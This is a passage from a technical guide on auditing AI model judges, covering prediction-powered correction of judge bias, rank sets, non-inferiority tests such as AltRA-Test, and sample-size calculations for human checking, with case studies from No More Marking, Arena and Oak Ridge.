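The pairs on which the judge abstains tend to be harder for people too. In Jung and colleagues' Chatbot Arena test, an average of 90% of annotators sided with the majority on pairs that the models judged, compared with 82% on pairs where the models abstained. A single person's choice is less reliable on those harder pairs, so the auditor should plan to collect more than one label for each.

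## Correcting a ranking with a small human sample

Calibration can show which pairs a judge should leave to people, but a judge that favours one system will still rank that system too high. A system ranking depends on averages over many verdicts, and an average is easier to correct than a single verdict. Prediction-powered inference corrects these averages. The auditor has the judge decide many pairs, uses a small random sample of human labels to measure how far the judge's average is from the human average, and adjusts for the difference.

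### The corrected win rate

Suppose the auditor wants to know system A's win rate against system B, the share of pairs on which people would prefer A's answer. For each pair, Y is 1 if a person prefers A and 0 otherwise, and f is the same for the judge. The judge alone decides N pairs, and both the judge and a person decide another n. The estimate is

win rate = (average of f over the N pairs) + (average of Y − f over the n pairs).

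The first average is precise but contains the judge's bias. The second estimates that bias with the opposite sign, so the two cancel on average, however large the bias is. The variance is

Var(f)/N + Var(Y − f)/n.

With many judge verdicts, their sampling error almost vanishes, and the precision depends on how much the difference between the human and judge verdicts varies from pair to pair. If the judge often errs in both directions, the correction adds more noise than the judge's verdicts remove.

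Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solved this problem by giving the judge an adjustable weight λ:

win rate = (average of Y over n) + λ × (average of f over N − average of f over n).

At λ = 0 this is the plain human average, and at λ = 1 it is the full correction. The two judge averages have the same expected value, so the added term is zero on average for any fixed λ. It helps because it reveals an unusual sample. If the judge prefers A more often in the labelled pairs than elsewhere, those pairs probably happen to suit A, and the human average is probably a little too high as well. The variance is now

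[Var(Y) − 2λ Cov(Y, f) + λ²(1 + n/N) Var(f)] / n,

where Cov(Y, f) is the covariance, which is large when person and judge tend to prefer A on the same pairs. The variance is smallest at

λ = Cov(Y, f) / ((1 + n/N) Var(f)).

When N is much larger than n, this is the slope of a regression of the human labels on the judge's verdicts.

In an invented example, a model judge picks A in 60% of 10,000 pairs. A person and the model both judge another 100 pairs, drawn at random from the same source.

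| | Person prefers A | Person prefers B | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge prefers A | 43 | 19 | 62 |
| Judge prefers B | 8 | 30 | 38 |
| Total | 51 | 49 | 100 |

The full correction gives 0.60 + (0.51 − 0.62), or 49%. The covariance is 0.43 − 0.51 × 0.62 = 0.114 and the variance of the judge's verdicts is 0.62 × 0.38 = 0.236, so the tuned weight λ is 0.114 / 0.236, or about 0.48. The tuned estimate is 0.51 + 0.48 × (0.60 − 0.62), or 50%.

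| Estimate | A's win rate | Standard error | Equivalent human labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge alone | 60% | 0.5 points | none, because of bias |
| People alone | 51% | 5.0 points | 100 |
| Full correction | 49% | 5.1 points | 96 |
| Tuned correction | 50% | 4.4 points | 128 |

The judge's figure has a tiny standard error, but it measures only how precisely the auditor knows the judge's preference. The tuned estimate has a 95% interval from about 41% to 59%, so the data don't support the judge's preference for A, but they don't rule out a modest human preference for either system.

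The full correction is slightly worse than ignoring the judge. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) shows that this happens whenever Var(f) is greater than 2 Cov(Y, f), and here Var(f) is 0.236 and 2 Cov(Y, f) is 0.228. In large samples, the tuned version is never worse than using the human labels alone. With a few dozen labels, the auditor can only estimate λ roughly, so that guarantee is less reliable.

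### How many human labels a judge is worth

Putting the best λ into the variance formula shows that the judge reduces the variance by the fraction r²/(1 + n/N), where r is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. With plentiful judge verdicts, each human label does the work of

1 / (1 − r²)

labels. In the invented case r is 0.47, which gives 1.28. Extra judge verdicts soon stop helping. Ten for each human label already give 91% of the possible reduction, and a hundred give 99%.

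The next table shows what 100 human labels are worth if people and the judge each choose A half the time. In that case, r is twice the agreement rate, minus one.

| Agreement rate | r | Full correction | Tuned correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 0.2 | 63 labels | 104 labels |
| 70% | 0.4 | 83 labels | 119 labels |
| 75% | 0.5 | 100 labels | 133 labels |
| 80% | 0.6 | 125 labels | 156 labels |
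| 90% | 0.8 | 250 labels | 278 labels |
| 95% | 0.9 | 500 labels | 526 labels |

A weak judge helps very little, however many verdicts it gives. Below 75% agreement, the full correction makes the estimate worse, so under the cost formula for splitting work between judge and people, auditors should ignore such a judge. The tuned correction still helps, but at 60% agreement it saves only four human labels in a hundred.

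Noise in the human labels also limits the gain. In the invented essay example, even a judge that always picked the majority view would agree with a single human label only 75% of the time, so a hundred labels would be as informative as 133 at most. For them to be as informative as 200, the judge would have to agree with single human labels on more than 85% of pairs.

### Why the judge rarely doubles the value of the labels

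Evaluators often need to rank new systems that are better than the available judge. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that in this situation a judge can save at most half of the human labels. They consider a system whose answers each get a true score of 1 or 0, from people or an answer key, and a judge that tries to predict that score. Their theorem assumes the following:

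- The judge's scores are also 1 or 0.
- The labelled answers are a uniform random sample.
- The estimate has to be unbiased whatever pattern the judge's errors follow.
- The judge agrees with the true score on at least half of the answers, but no more often than the system earns a 1.

The first of the proof's two steps uses the Cramér-Rao bound, a standard result on the lowest variance an unbiased estimate can have. Dorner and colleagues calculated the bound for this problem and found that the tuned correction reaches it, so no unbiased method can do better than 1/(1 − r²).

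The second step is to find the largest possible r². For a given agreement rate, r² depends on whether the judge's mistakes are rejecting good answers or accepting bad ones. Checking every combination shows that r² never exceeds one half, so the gain never exceeds two. The best case occurs when the judge's agreement rate equals the system's success rate, b, and the judge's only mistakes are rejecting good answers. Then r² is 1 − 1/(2b), and the gain is 2b.

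If a system succeeds on 90% of questions and a judge agrees with the true score on 90%, the value of 100 labels depends on which errors the judge makes. They are worth 180 if all the errors are rejections of good answers. If the errors split evenly between rejecting good answers and accepting bad ones, r² is only 0.20 and the 100 labels are worth 125. In the table above, 90% agreement made them worth 278. Agreement is less informative here because a judge can match a very successful system's scores most of the time just by accepting nearly everything. Kappa removes this chance agreement.

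A judge that knows only part of what each system knows is worse still. Suppose a judge answers 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and marks systems by comparing their answers with its own. System A gets the same 70 right and ten more, and system B gets the same 70 right and 20 more. The judge marks these extra correct answers wrong and marks any mistakes it shares with a system right, so A scores 90 and B scores 80, although their true scores are 80 and 90. Dorner and colleagues showed that a judge of this kind always reverses the ranking completely, and that correcting it makes 100 labels worth at most 112.5.

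They also estimated the best possible gain on real data. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, it was below two, often far below, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. With GPT-4 judging chatbot answers on MT-Bench, it came close to two for some systems but never reached it. These judges date from 2024 or earlier. Newer judges are more accurate, but so are the systems they judge, and the theorem depends only on how their accuracies compare.

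The limit doesn't apply when judging is much easier than doing the task, or when a strong judge assesses weaker systems. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the system, the maximum gain rises from two to four. The limit also seldom applies to contests between two similar systems, because a win rate near 50% is below most judges' agreement rates. The fourth assumption then fails, and only the general formula holds. Letting the judge give probabilities instead of verdicts helps somewhat. It raised the gain slightly above two when Llama 3.1 405B judged a model five points less accurate. Targeted sampling can also exceed the limit in principle, but when Dorner and colleagues split MMLU into its 57 subjects, the gain exceeded two in only six subjects with Claude judging the slightly weaker GPT-4, and in one with Llama 3.1 405B as the judge.

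An auditor can also accept an estimate that may be slightly biased but is steadier when labels are few. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate a system's failure rate together with the judge's two error rates, and use the labelled answers to keep those error rates within a plausible range. Their method's mean squared error was up to 9% lower than that of comparable methods. A version that treats the judge's confident and unconfident verdicts separately reduced mean squared error by up to 30%. These are the largest improvements they found, so the method makes little difference to a typical audit.

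### Correcting a search metric

Search evaluation is harder to correct because people label single documents, while the metric describes a whole query. *PRECISE* (Divekar and Majumder, 2026) adapts the correction to P@K, the share of the first K results that are relevant. The judge gives each result a probability of being relevant. PRECISE then lists every combination of relevant and irrelevant results (16 for four results) and averages P@K over them, weighted by their probabilities. For P@K, this equals the mean of the K probabilities, so the longer calculation would matter only for metrics that aren't plain averages.

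The paper tests the method on ESCI, a public collection of shopping queries, by repeatedly drawing 30 queries with human labels on the top four results. The human labels alone gave a standard error of 4.45 points. Adding Claude 3 Sonnet's judgments on 60,000 other queries reduced it to 3.50, about the same as having people label 48 queries. Claude 3 Haiku reduced it to 3.86 at a twelfth of the cost. Another table in the paper gives 4.45 for Sonnet in the same set-up, which would mean no gain. That may be a copying error, since it matches the human-only figure and the same table shows gains with fewer queries.

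Divekar and Majumder then used PRECISE on an Amazon shopping service in India, where many customers mix Hindi and English. They compared the existing search with two variants in which a model rewrote the queries first. Variant 1 translated them and corrected mistakes. Variant 2 also kept Indian product terms such as "kurti". Experts labelled results for 100 queries in two hours, and Sonnet judged another 8,400. The table shows P@4, counting partial matches as irrelevant. (The company shifted the published figures to hide the real ones.)

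| Source | Existing search | Variant 1 | Variant 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 queries labelled by people | 61.1% | 65.7% | 63.6% |
| Sonnet's verdicts alone | 82.0% | 84.0% | 84.3% |
| Corrected estimate | 55.3% | 60.3% | 59.4% |

An A/B test showed the three versions to different customers. Variant 1 raised daily sales by 4.07% and variant 2 by 1.74%. The corrected estimate had ranked the three versions in the same order.

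This is weaker support for the method than it looks, because the human labels alone gave the same order. The corrected gap between the variants is also under one point, and it reverses when the metric covers only the first result or the first two. With 100 labelled queries and no published intervals, the order could easily have been luck. There is better support for the conclusion that both rewrites beat the existing search, which Sonnet's uncorrected verdicts also showed.

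### Rank sets

A ranking of several systems needs a separate correction for each system, because equal leniency toward all of them doesn't change their order. People therefore have to label some answers from each system. The same method could correct a ranking of individual items, such as essays, by treating each item as a system. But 200 essays with 50 labelled comparisons each would need 5,000 human labels, since each comparison involves two essays.

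Even after correction, the win rates are often too close to settle every position. Chatzi, Straitouri and colleagues (2024), in *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models*, therefore report a rank set for each system, which is the range of positions it could hold given the evidence:

1. Calculate the corrected win rate of every system against the others, along with the variances and covariances of these estimates.
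2. Build a joint confidence region that contains all the true win rates at once with a chosen probability, such as 95%.
3. For each pair of systems, check whether any point in the region gives them equal win rates. If none does, their order is settled.
4. A system's best possible position is one plus the number of systems that are certainly better. Its worst possible position is the total number of systems minus the number that are certainly worse.

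Step 3 compares the gap between two win rates with its standard error. With four systems and 95% confidence, the gap must be more than 3.08 standard errors. For example, if each gap had a standard error of 3 points, a gap would have to exceed 9.2 points.

| System | Corrected win rate | Certainly better | Certainly worse | Rank set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 62% | none | C, D | 1 to 2 |
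| B | 55% | none | D | 1 to 3 |
| C | 50% | A | D | 2 to 3 |
| D | 33% | A, B, C | none | 4 |

An organisation can drop the worst system, but to pick the best it has to choose between A and B or collect more labels. In large samples, the probability that every rank set contains its system's true position is at least the chosen level. This holds however bad the judge is, although a bad judge leaves the rank sets wide.

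Chatzi and colleagues tested the method on 12 chatbots. In each of 1,000 trials, they drew 6,336 Chatbot Arena comparisons and used the human votes on only 990 of them, 15 for each pair of chatbots. They compared the results with rank sets based on all 6,336 votes. Rank sets based on GPT-4's verdicts alone were narrow but often misplaced. The most likely position differed from the one based on all the votes for seven of the 12 chatbots, including the top two. After correction, it differed for three. The comparison slightly favors the corrected version, because the 990 votes it uses are among the 6,336.

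Correction with GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus gave a better balance of width and accuracy than the 990 votes alone. Accuracy improved quickly with the first few hundred human votes and more slowly after that.

### When earlier votes decide which pair comes next

These methods assume that people label a random sample. But ranking platforms often use earlier votes to choose the next comparison, for example by concentrating on systems near the top. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, November 2026) extends the correction to this case. Its method, PP-Rank, estimates Bradley-Terry strengths. As in active sampling, it weights each human vote by one over the chance that the platform would show that pair at that moment. It can also give the judge a different weight for each pair of systems, so that the judge counts for less on pairs it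 predicts badly.

The weighting matters because real votes never fit a Bradley-Terry model exactly. Without it, the ranking depends partly on how often the platform shows each pair, because the most frequently shown pairs dominate the fit, and collecting more votes doesn't fix this.

PP-Rank calculates confidence intervals for all the differences in strength at once. It certifies that one system beats another if the whole interval for their difference lies above zero, and it derives rank sets from these certified orderings. For example, a system whose worst possible position is third has a certified place in the top three. This test is less strict than one based on a joint region. For 12 systems with equally precise, independent scores, a gap has to exceed about 3.3 standard errors, compared with 4.6 for a joint region. Certified rankings can still be hard to get from votes alone. Sargent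 and colleagues note that in October 2026 the rank set of the top model on Arena's mathematics leaderboard ran from 1 to 29.

They tested PP-Rank with ten systems, 10,000 votes and judge predictions on 30,000 more prompts. The votes came from a reward model playing the part of the users, so the results show that the statistics work but not how well current judges predict people. The main findings were:

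- When the platform concentrated on the top systems, 90% intervals from PP-Rank contained the true difference at least 88% of the time for every pair. The tuned correction without weights had intervals that never contained it for at least one pair.
- Adding the judge cut the mean squared error of the strengths by 36%, which is worth about 56% more votes.
- In a test of finding the single best system, votes on random pairs certified the right answer in 38% of trials. Choosing pairs to settle that question raised this to 52%, and adding the judge raised it to 74%.

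The extra precision can also save money. Comparing two expensive systems costs more than comparing two cheap ones, so PP-Rank can show the expensive ones less often when the judge makes up for the lost precision. In a second simulation, with four systems priced from $0.07 to $40 per million tokens, the savings depended heavily on the judge.

| Judge's predictions | Cost saved |
| --- | --- |
| Perfect | 52.6% |
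| Three parts perfect, one part poor | 40.7% |
| Half perfect, half poor | 14.3% |
| One part perfect, three parts poor | 2.0% |
| Poor | 0.2% |

This saves money on running the systems. The number of human votes stayed at 5,000 throughout. The 53% in the paper's summary requires a judge that gives the exact probability of every human preference.

Sargent and colleagues also proved that a platform can't phase out human votes on a pair of systems and keep the usual precision. If the chance of showing the pair to people shrinks towards zero, a well-behaved estimate of its win rate may still improve, but its error can't fall in proportion to one over the square root of the total number of votes. The theorem assumes that people's choices are partly unpredictable and that the chance they prefer a given system is the same for every prompt. Suppose the chance of showing the pair at vote t is 1/√t.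 People will have compared the pair about 200 times after 10,000 votes and about 2,000 times after 1,000,000. A hundredfold increase in total votes brings only a tenfold increase on this pair, so the error falls by a factor of about three instead of ten. The judge can't make up for the missing human votes because only human votes reveal its bias on that pair.

### What breaks the correction

The correction fails most seriously when the labelled items differ from the ones the judge ranks. Suppose a judge overstates A's win rate by 20 points on long prompts and not at all on short ones, and half of all prompts are long. The true bias is 10 points. If only a fifth of the labelled prompts are long, because short ones take less time to label, the sample shows a bias of 4 points. The fully corrected win rate is then 6 points too high, and more labels with the same mix only narrow the interval around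 the wrong number. Divekar (2026), in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, names this mismatch as a limitation of PRECISE and gives change over time as one possible cause.

An auditor can prevent the problem by drawing the labelled items at random from the full set, or by drawing them with known probabilities and weighting them accordingly. An auditor who inherits a set of labels can at least check whether the judge behaves the same way on the labelled items as on the rest. In the invented case, the judge chose A on 62% of the labelled pairs and 60% of the others, a difference well within chance. In the Indian search data, the corrected figures are four to six points below the human ones, so Sonnet rated the labelled queries several points higher than the others. Chance might explain a gap of that size in 100 queries, but the auditor should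 find out how the team chose them. A sample can pass this check and still be unrepresentative, because the judge's bias can differ between two sets of items even when its average verdict is the same.

Reusing labels can also hide bias. If a team rewrites the judge's prompt until it matches the 100 human labels, the judge will look less biased on those 100 pairs than it is elsewhere, and the correction will be too small. Fitting a calibration curve to the same labels has a similar effect, especially if the curve is flexible and there are few labels. Divekar and Majumder fitted an isotonic curve to the labelled set that they also used for the correction, sometimes with only 30 queries. An auditor can avoid this by fitting the curve on one half of the labels and measuring the bias on the other, then swapping the halves and averaging the results.

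The standard errors also assume that the labelled pairs are independent, so if 100 pairs come from only 20 prompts, the auditor should resample whole prompts. If the people who supply the labels share a bias with the judge, the sample will not reveal that bias.

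## Deciding how much human checking is enough

Correcting a judge's ranking takes new human labels every time, and most organisations adopt a judge to pay for fewer labels. Before they let it rank alone, or with only a small share of human judgments, they need evidence that it is not much worse than the people it replaces. The number of labels needed for that evidence depends on what they want to claim and how much harm a wrong ranking would do.

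### Testing for an acceptable loss

Finding no statistically significant difference between a judge and people does not show that the judge is just as good, though teams often conclude that it does. In an invented example, a second teacher agrees with the first on 16 of 20 pairs, and the judge agrees with the first on 12 of 20 other pairs. The judge's shortfall of 20 percentage points is not significant (p = 0.16), but its 95% interval runs from −8 to 48 points, so the judge may be slightly better than the second teacher or far worse. Small samples rarely produce significant differences, so teams that reason this way are more likely to accept a worse judge when they collect fewer labels.

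A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. Before collecting labels, the organisation sets a margin, the largest loss against human judges that it would accept. The auditor then assumes that the loss is at least that large, and rejects this assumption only if the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval for the loss is below the margin. With a margin of 5 points, the judge in the example fails because its interval reaches 43 points.

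A judge can also pass even though people do significantly better. Suppose the second teacher agrees with the first on 82% of 3,000 pairs, and the judge agrees with the first on 79% of another 3,000. The difference is significant (p = 0.003), but the upper limit for the loss is 4.7 points, so the judge passes with a margin of 5. The auditor has to choose the margin before seeing the data, because choosing 5 after seeing an upper limit of 4.7 doesn't test anything.

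In *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities*, Ding, Thomson and colleagues (2025) studied proposals for neutron beam time at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the US, where they work. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash compare every pair of proposals in each application round, then fitted a Bradley-Terry ranking to the results. To check whether the proposals that led to publications had ranked high, they calculated the average position of those proposals, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top, weighted by number of publications. On one instrument the model's ranking scored 0.481 and the reviewers' ranking 0.474, with standard deviations across rounds of 0.079 and 0.110. The difference was not significant, and they drew the weaker kind of conclusion, that the model was no worse than people.

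They had at most 20 rounds. If the errors of the two rankings were independent, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −0.05 to +0.07. Setting a non-inferiority margin would define whether a loss of 0.05 matters, but the comparison would still be uninformative. A random order scores about 0.5, so neither ranking seems to have predicted publications on that measure. A non-inferiority test is useful only if the human rankers do better than chance, because two rankings that both fail to predict an outcome will look equally good.

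### The Alternative Annotator Test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, built a non-inferiority test around the choice that an organisation faces, between using the judge and recruiting one more person. It works as follows:

1. Have at least three people and the judge label the same 50 to 100 randomly chosen items.
2. Leave out one person. On each item, check whether the judge or that person agrees better with the others.
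3. Calculate the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the judge. Ties count towards both.
4. Test whether the judge's share is greater than the person's share minus a margin, ε, which reflects how much more human labels cost.
5. Repeat this for every person, and correct the p-values for the number of tests.
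6. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the people. For high-stakes uses the auditor can demand more.

Suppose three teachers and a judge each choose the better essay in 100 pairs, and an auditor compares the judge with the first teacher by how well each agrees with the other two. The judge agrees better on 15 pairs, the first teacher agrees better on 12, and they tie on 73. Counting ties for both, the judge does at least as well as the teacher on 88% of pairs, and the teacher does at least as well as the judge on 85%. With no margin, the judge's 3-point lead isn't significant (p = 0.28). With a margin of 10 points, the auditor only has to show that the judge doesn't trail by 10 points or more, and p falls to 0.007.

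Calderon and colleagues tried six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, with four prompting techniques on ten datasets. On nine datasets, at least one combination of model and prompting technique passed. This count is generous, because the best of 24 combinations may have passed by luck. An organisation that tries several prompts and keeps the best one should test it again on new labels.

The Statistical Turing Test, which He and colleagues proposed in 2025, compares whole panels. The auditor replaces all of one person's labels with the judge's, measures how much agreement within the panel changes, and repeats this for each person. The judge passes if the change stays within a margin derived from the gap between two groups of people, so a judge that raises agreement too much fails. This rule suits a study of how people's opinions vary, but an organisation that wants a reliable ranking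 has no reason to reject such a judge.

### AltRA-Test

Both of these tests require the same people to label every item, which is rare when hundreds of crowd workers each label a few. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, a paper from November, found that 11 of their 20 datasets did not meet this requirement. Their version needs at least three human labels on each item, but it doesn't matter whose they are:

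1. Draw as many items as the dataset has, at random and with replacement. For each one, draw three of its human labels.
2. Calculate the agreement among these labels, R_human. Omar and colleagues use Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but allows more than two raters.
3. On each item, replace one of the three labels at random with the judge's, and calculate the agreement again. This is R_mixed.
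4. Calculate R_mixed − R_human + 0.1 × (1 − R_human). The last term is the margin, which lets disagreement grow by a tenth.
5. Repeat this several hundred times. The judge passes if at least 95% of the results are above zero.

The margin is somewhat wider than it looks. The judge supplies one of three labels, which takes part in two of the three comparisons between labels, so the judge can be about 15% more likely to disagree with a person than another person is. For two-way choices where people agree 80% of the time, the judge can pass by agreeing with them 77% of the time. If people agree only 62.5% of the time, the limit is about 57%, which is close to guessing. In the simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass when human agreement was below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2.

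That condition excludes some of the data behind system rankings. Human agreement was 0.12 or lower on all their collections of preferences between generated images, videos and speech clips, and 0.28 on MultiPref, a collection of preferences between text answers.

The researchers tested 18 models, but not every model could handle every kind of data, so there were 201 combinations of judge and dataset. Judges passed in 71 (35%) with the default prompt and in 95 (47%) with each judge's best prompt, though the second count again includes some lucky passes. Results depended heavily on the task. Every judge passed on one collection of reviews, and none passed on a collection about loneliness, where people agreed at 0.90 and the best mixed panel reached only 0.61. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best record, passing on 16 of 20 datasets with at least one prompt. Two of the six researchers work at Google,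 which makes Gemini.

One image dataset came with correct answers, which made it possible to check the test itself. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

About 100 items were often enough. In simulations, judges that were more accurate than people passed 88% of the time with 100 items and 98% with 200. In the real data, the judges that passed with 300 items needed a median of 111. These figures are for judges good enough to pass, and a judge near the passing limit needs many more items. The simulations used four possible labels, and Omar and colleagues found that tasks with only two, such as choosing the better essay, require more items. Each item needs three human labels, so 100 items require 300 labels.

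### From labels to orderings and shortlists

The Alternative Annotator Test and AltRA-Test both show whether a judge's labels can stand in for a person's, but not whether the resulting ranking can. A judge could pass while marking down every short essay, if short essays are a small part of the sample. In Omar and colleagues' simulations, a judge that followed the views of the larger of two groups passed at high rates. Conversely, some judges in the judge-swap study had low agreement on single contests but still ordered the systems almost as people did.

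To support a claim about an ordering, the auditor has to test the ordering itself. The auditor can turn the earlier comparison of the judge's tau with a left-out person's into a non-inferiority test by setting a margin. In each resample, the auditor subtracts the judge's tau from the left-out person's. The judge passes if the upper confidence limit for this difference is below the margin. A margin of 0.05 means that the judge may misorder an additional 2.5% of the pairs compared with a person. The auditor should also run the earlier checks for length, topic or authorship.

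If the ranking is used only to pick the top ten, the loss should count wrong picks. In the earlier example of a funder with 200 applications and money for ten, the judge can choose a weak application, which people will notice when they read the winners, or rank a strong one so low that nobody reads it.

Confirming that omissions of this kind are rare takes a lot of reading, and ruling them out means reading almost every application. Suppose people read the judge's top 30 and choose the best ten, then read a random sample of the other 170 to look for anything better than their tenth choice. If they read 107 of these and find nothing, they can be 95% confident that the 170 include no more than two such applications. To be equally confident that there are none, they would have to read 162 of the 170, which leaves little reason to use the judge.

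### How many labels a claim takes

Suppose people agree with each other on 83% of pairs and a school accepts a loss of 5 points, so the judge has to show agreement above a floor of 78%. The number of pairs is

n = [1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²,

where p₀ is the floor and p₁ is the judge's true agreement rate. The 1.645 gives a one-sided 5% test, in which a judge exactly at the floor passes one time in twenty. The 0.842 gives 80% power, so a judge with true agreement p₁ passes four times in five.

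| Floor | Judge's true agreement | Pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 78% | 88% | 90 |
| 78% | 83% | 400 |
| 78% | 81% | 1,140 |
| 80.5% | 83% | 1,500 |

Halving the gap between the judge's agreement rate and the floor roughly quadruples the number of pairs needed. With 400 pairs, the judge has to match the human label on about 326 (81.5%).

This calculation assumes that the 83% agreement rate between people is known. If it isn't, the auditor can have two people label each pair and compare how often the judge and the second person match the first. This requires about 6.2 × s / margin² pairs, where s is the share of pairs on which only one of the two matches the first person. If s is 25% and the judge is truly as good as the second person, a 5-point margin requires about 620 pairs, or 1,240 labels.

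Rare but serious errors, such as placing an excellent essay near the bottom, need a separate calculation. If people check n random judgments and find no serious error, the 95% upper limit for the error rate is about 3/n, or 1% for 300 checks. Finding one error among the 300 raises the limit to 1.6%, and lowering it to 1% would then take about 473 checks in total, with no further errors. Auditors should expect to find at least one serious error, because even at a true rate of one in 400, more than half of samples of 300 would contain one.

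Ranking closely matched systems takes many more votes. At the same error rates, an auditor needs about 1.55/δ² votes to show which of two systems people prefer, where δ is how far the true win rate is from 50%. A win rate of 60% needs about 155 votes, 55% needs 620 and 51% needs 15,500. To confirm the full order of ten systems, the auditor has to test nine neighbouring pairs, and the closest pair accounts for most of the votes.

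Checking subgroups separately also requires more pairs. If a school wants to certify that agreement is above 78% for each of five groups of pupils, 400 pairs per group aren't enough. Each group would pass with probability 0.8, so all five would pass with probability 0.8⁵, or 33%, even if the judge were good enough for every group. For an 80% chance that all five pass, the auditor needs about 700 pairs per group, or 3,500 in total. The auditor doesn't need to correct for multiple tests here, because a single failure blocks the claim, but would need to if the school planned to use the judge in whichever groups passed.

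### A share of judgments or a number of judgments

No More Marking, a British company, sells comparative judgement to schools. Teachers and AI judges choose the better of two pieces of writing, and the company turns the choices into a scale. It recommends that AI make 90% of the judgments and teachers 10%. The company's *AI is uncannily good at judging writing* describes an assessment of about 70,000 pieces of writing from 177 secondary schools. Teachers made 133,983 decisions, and the AI agreed with 83% of them.

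The company calls this similar to typical agreement between people. But Schools Week's *Using AI to judge writing could ‘revolutionise’ assessment*, a report on the company's earlier trial, puts typical human agreement at 87%. In that trial, the AI agreed with 81% of 3,640 decisions. With the 133,983 decisions here, the sampling error is tiny, so the verdict depends on the margin by which the AI is allowed to fall below the human rate. If 87% is the right comparison, a judge at 83% passes with a margin of 5 points and fails with a margin of 3. The company doesn't state a margin, and the 87% comes from a different assessment.

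Large disagreements matter more to a pupil than the overall disagreement rate. On a scale from about 300 to 700, half of the 22,913 disagreements involved pieces no more than 15 points apart, and 90% no more than 45. Only 324, or 0.24% of all the human decisions, involved pieces more than 80 points apart. The company attributes all of the very large ones to human error. The largest involved a piece in bad handwriting that turned out to be good once the AI had typed it out. After the earlier trial, company staff talked to some of the teachers concerned, who accepted that handwriting had biased them or said that they had clicked the wrong button.

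These explanations are plausible, but the review was not blind, and the company was assessing its own product. The scale is also based mostly on the AI's judgments, so a gap of 80 points shows that the AI consistently judges one piece to be better, but not that a group of teachers would agree. A consistent AI mistake could therefore look like a teacher's error. Stronger evidence comes from 2,297 pupils who had also taken a human-judged test the previous September. Their scores on the two tests correlated at 0.65, compared with 0.58 between two earlier human-judged tests, so the AI was probably measuring much the same quality as teachers do.

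Having humans make 10% of the judgments is more than enough to test the AI's overall agreement rate in a national assessment, but not in a single class. In No More Marking's *An AI marking case study*, a teacher with 26 pupils made 26 of the 260 judgments and agreed with the AI on 62% of them. The 95% interval runs from about 43% to 78%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. The company explains that the pupils had similar abilities, which would make the pairs hard to judge, and reports a reliability of 0.88 for the scores. But the AI made nine tenths of the judgments, so that figure mainly reflects the AI's consistency.

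At ten judgments per piece, a 10% human share produces 400 human decisions only if 400 pupils take part. The teacher in the case study spent about 42 seconds on each decision, so 400 would take under five hours, which a department could share. A teacher with a single class has to rely on evidence from elsewhere that the model judge works on this kind of writing, and can then use their own reading to check particular pupils' marks.

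AI can't be the only marker for regulated qualifications in England, however large the sample used to check it. The exams regulator, Ofqual, defines an assessor as a person, and Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* tells schools and colleges that this rules out AI as the only marker. The definition sets no minimum share of human marking, so it doesn't settle whether 10% would be acceptable. Ofqual's working paper *Principles of AI use in marking* discusses how AI might be used in high-stakes marking and what evidence of validity it would need.

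### Provisional rankings

Arena takes days to collect users' votes on a new chatbot, so the company now also publishes AutoEval scores within an hour. These scores come from a reward model, which is trained on millions of earlier votes to predict which answer people prefer. The reward model compares the new chatbot's answers with those of other models on real users' prompts. Arena labels the scores "AutoEval" and updates them once enough people have voted.

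To test AutoEval, Arena trained a reward model on votes up to April 2026 and scored models released later. The rank correlation with the live scores was above 0.98. If that is Spearman's rho over 40 models, a typical model could still be two places off. When two models' live scores were more than 10 points apart, AutoEval picked the higher-scoring one over 90% of the time, and beyond 15 points it always did. Within 5 points, the votes can't separate the models, so there is no human result to check AutoEval against.

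On the Elo scale, a model with a 10-point lead wins 51.4% of contests. Confirming that lead from direct contests alone would take about 7,500 votes, and confirming a 5-point lead would take about 30,000. Contests with other models reduce the number of votes needed, but the gaps between leading models are often this small. AutoEval is therefore well suited to drawing up a shortlist but much less suited to picking a winner.

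Arena developed the reward model and also reports its accuracy, so it has an interest in a good result. If its figures are too optimistic, the harm is limited because human votes replace each provisional score within days. Sargent and colleagues proved that a platform can't phase out human votes without losing precision, which is another reason to keep collecting them.

### Rankings of research proposals

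A funder who ranks proposals can't correct mistakes as quickly, because nobody finds out what a rejected project would have achieved. The evidence that model judges can replace people is also weaker for ranking proposals.

Ding and colleagues found a typical correlation of about 0.6 between the model ranking and the reviewers' ranking, ranging from roughly 0.2 to 0.8 across rounds. At most three experts had scored each proposal, so it's hard to tell whether 0.6 is good without knowing how well two panels of reviewers correlate with each other. The team also used the human scores to break ties in the model ranking, which slightly inflates the correlation.

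Ding and colleagues also report that every correlation rose to at least 0.5 after they removed the 10% of proposals on which the two rankings differed most. Removing the largest disagreements would raise the correlation between any two rankings. For two unrelated ones, removing 10% raises it from zero to about 0.23. They suggest sending the removed proposals, which are the ones a funder most needs to look at, to the review committee. That is a good use of a cheap ranking. Comparing all pairs among 40 proposals with the model cost under $4 by their estimate, while a single human review cost about $55. They work for the laboratory that runs the facility and would benefit from a lighter reviewing load, but they propose the model as an aid to reviewers, not a replacement.

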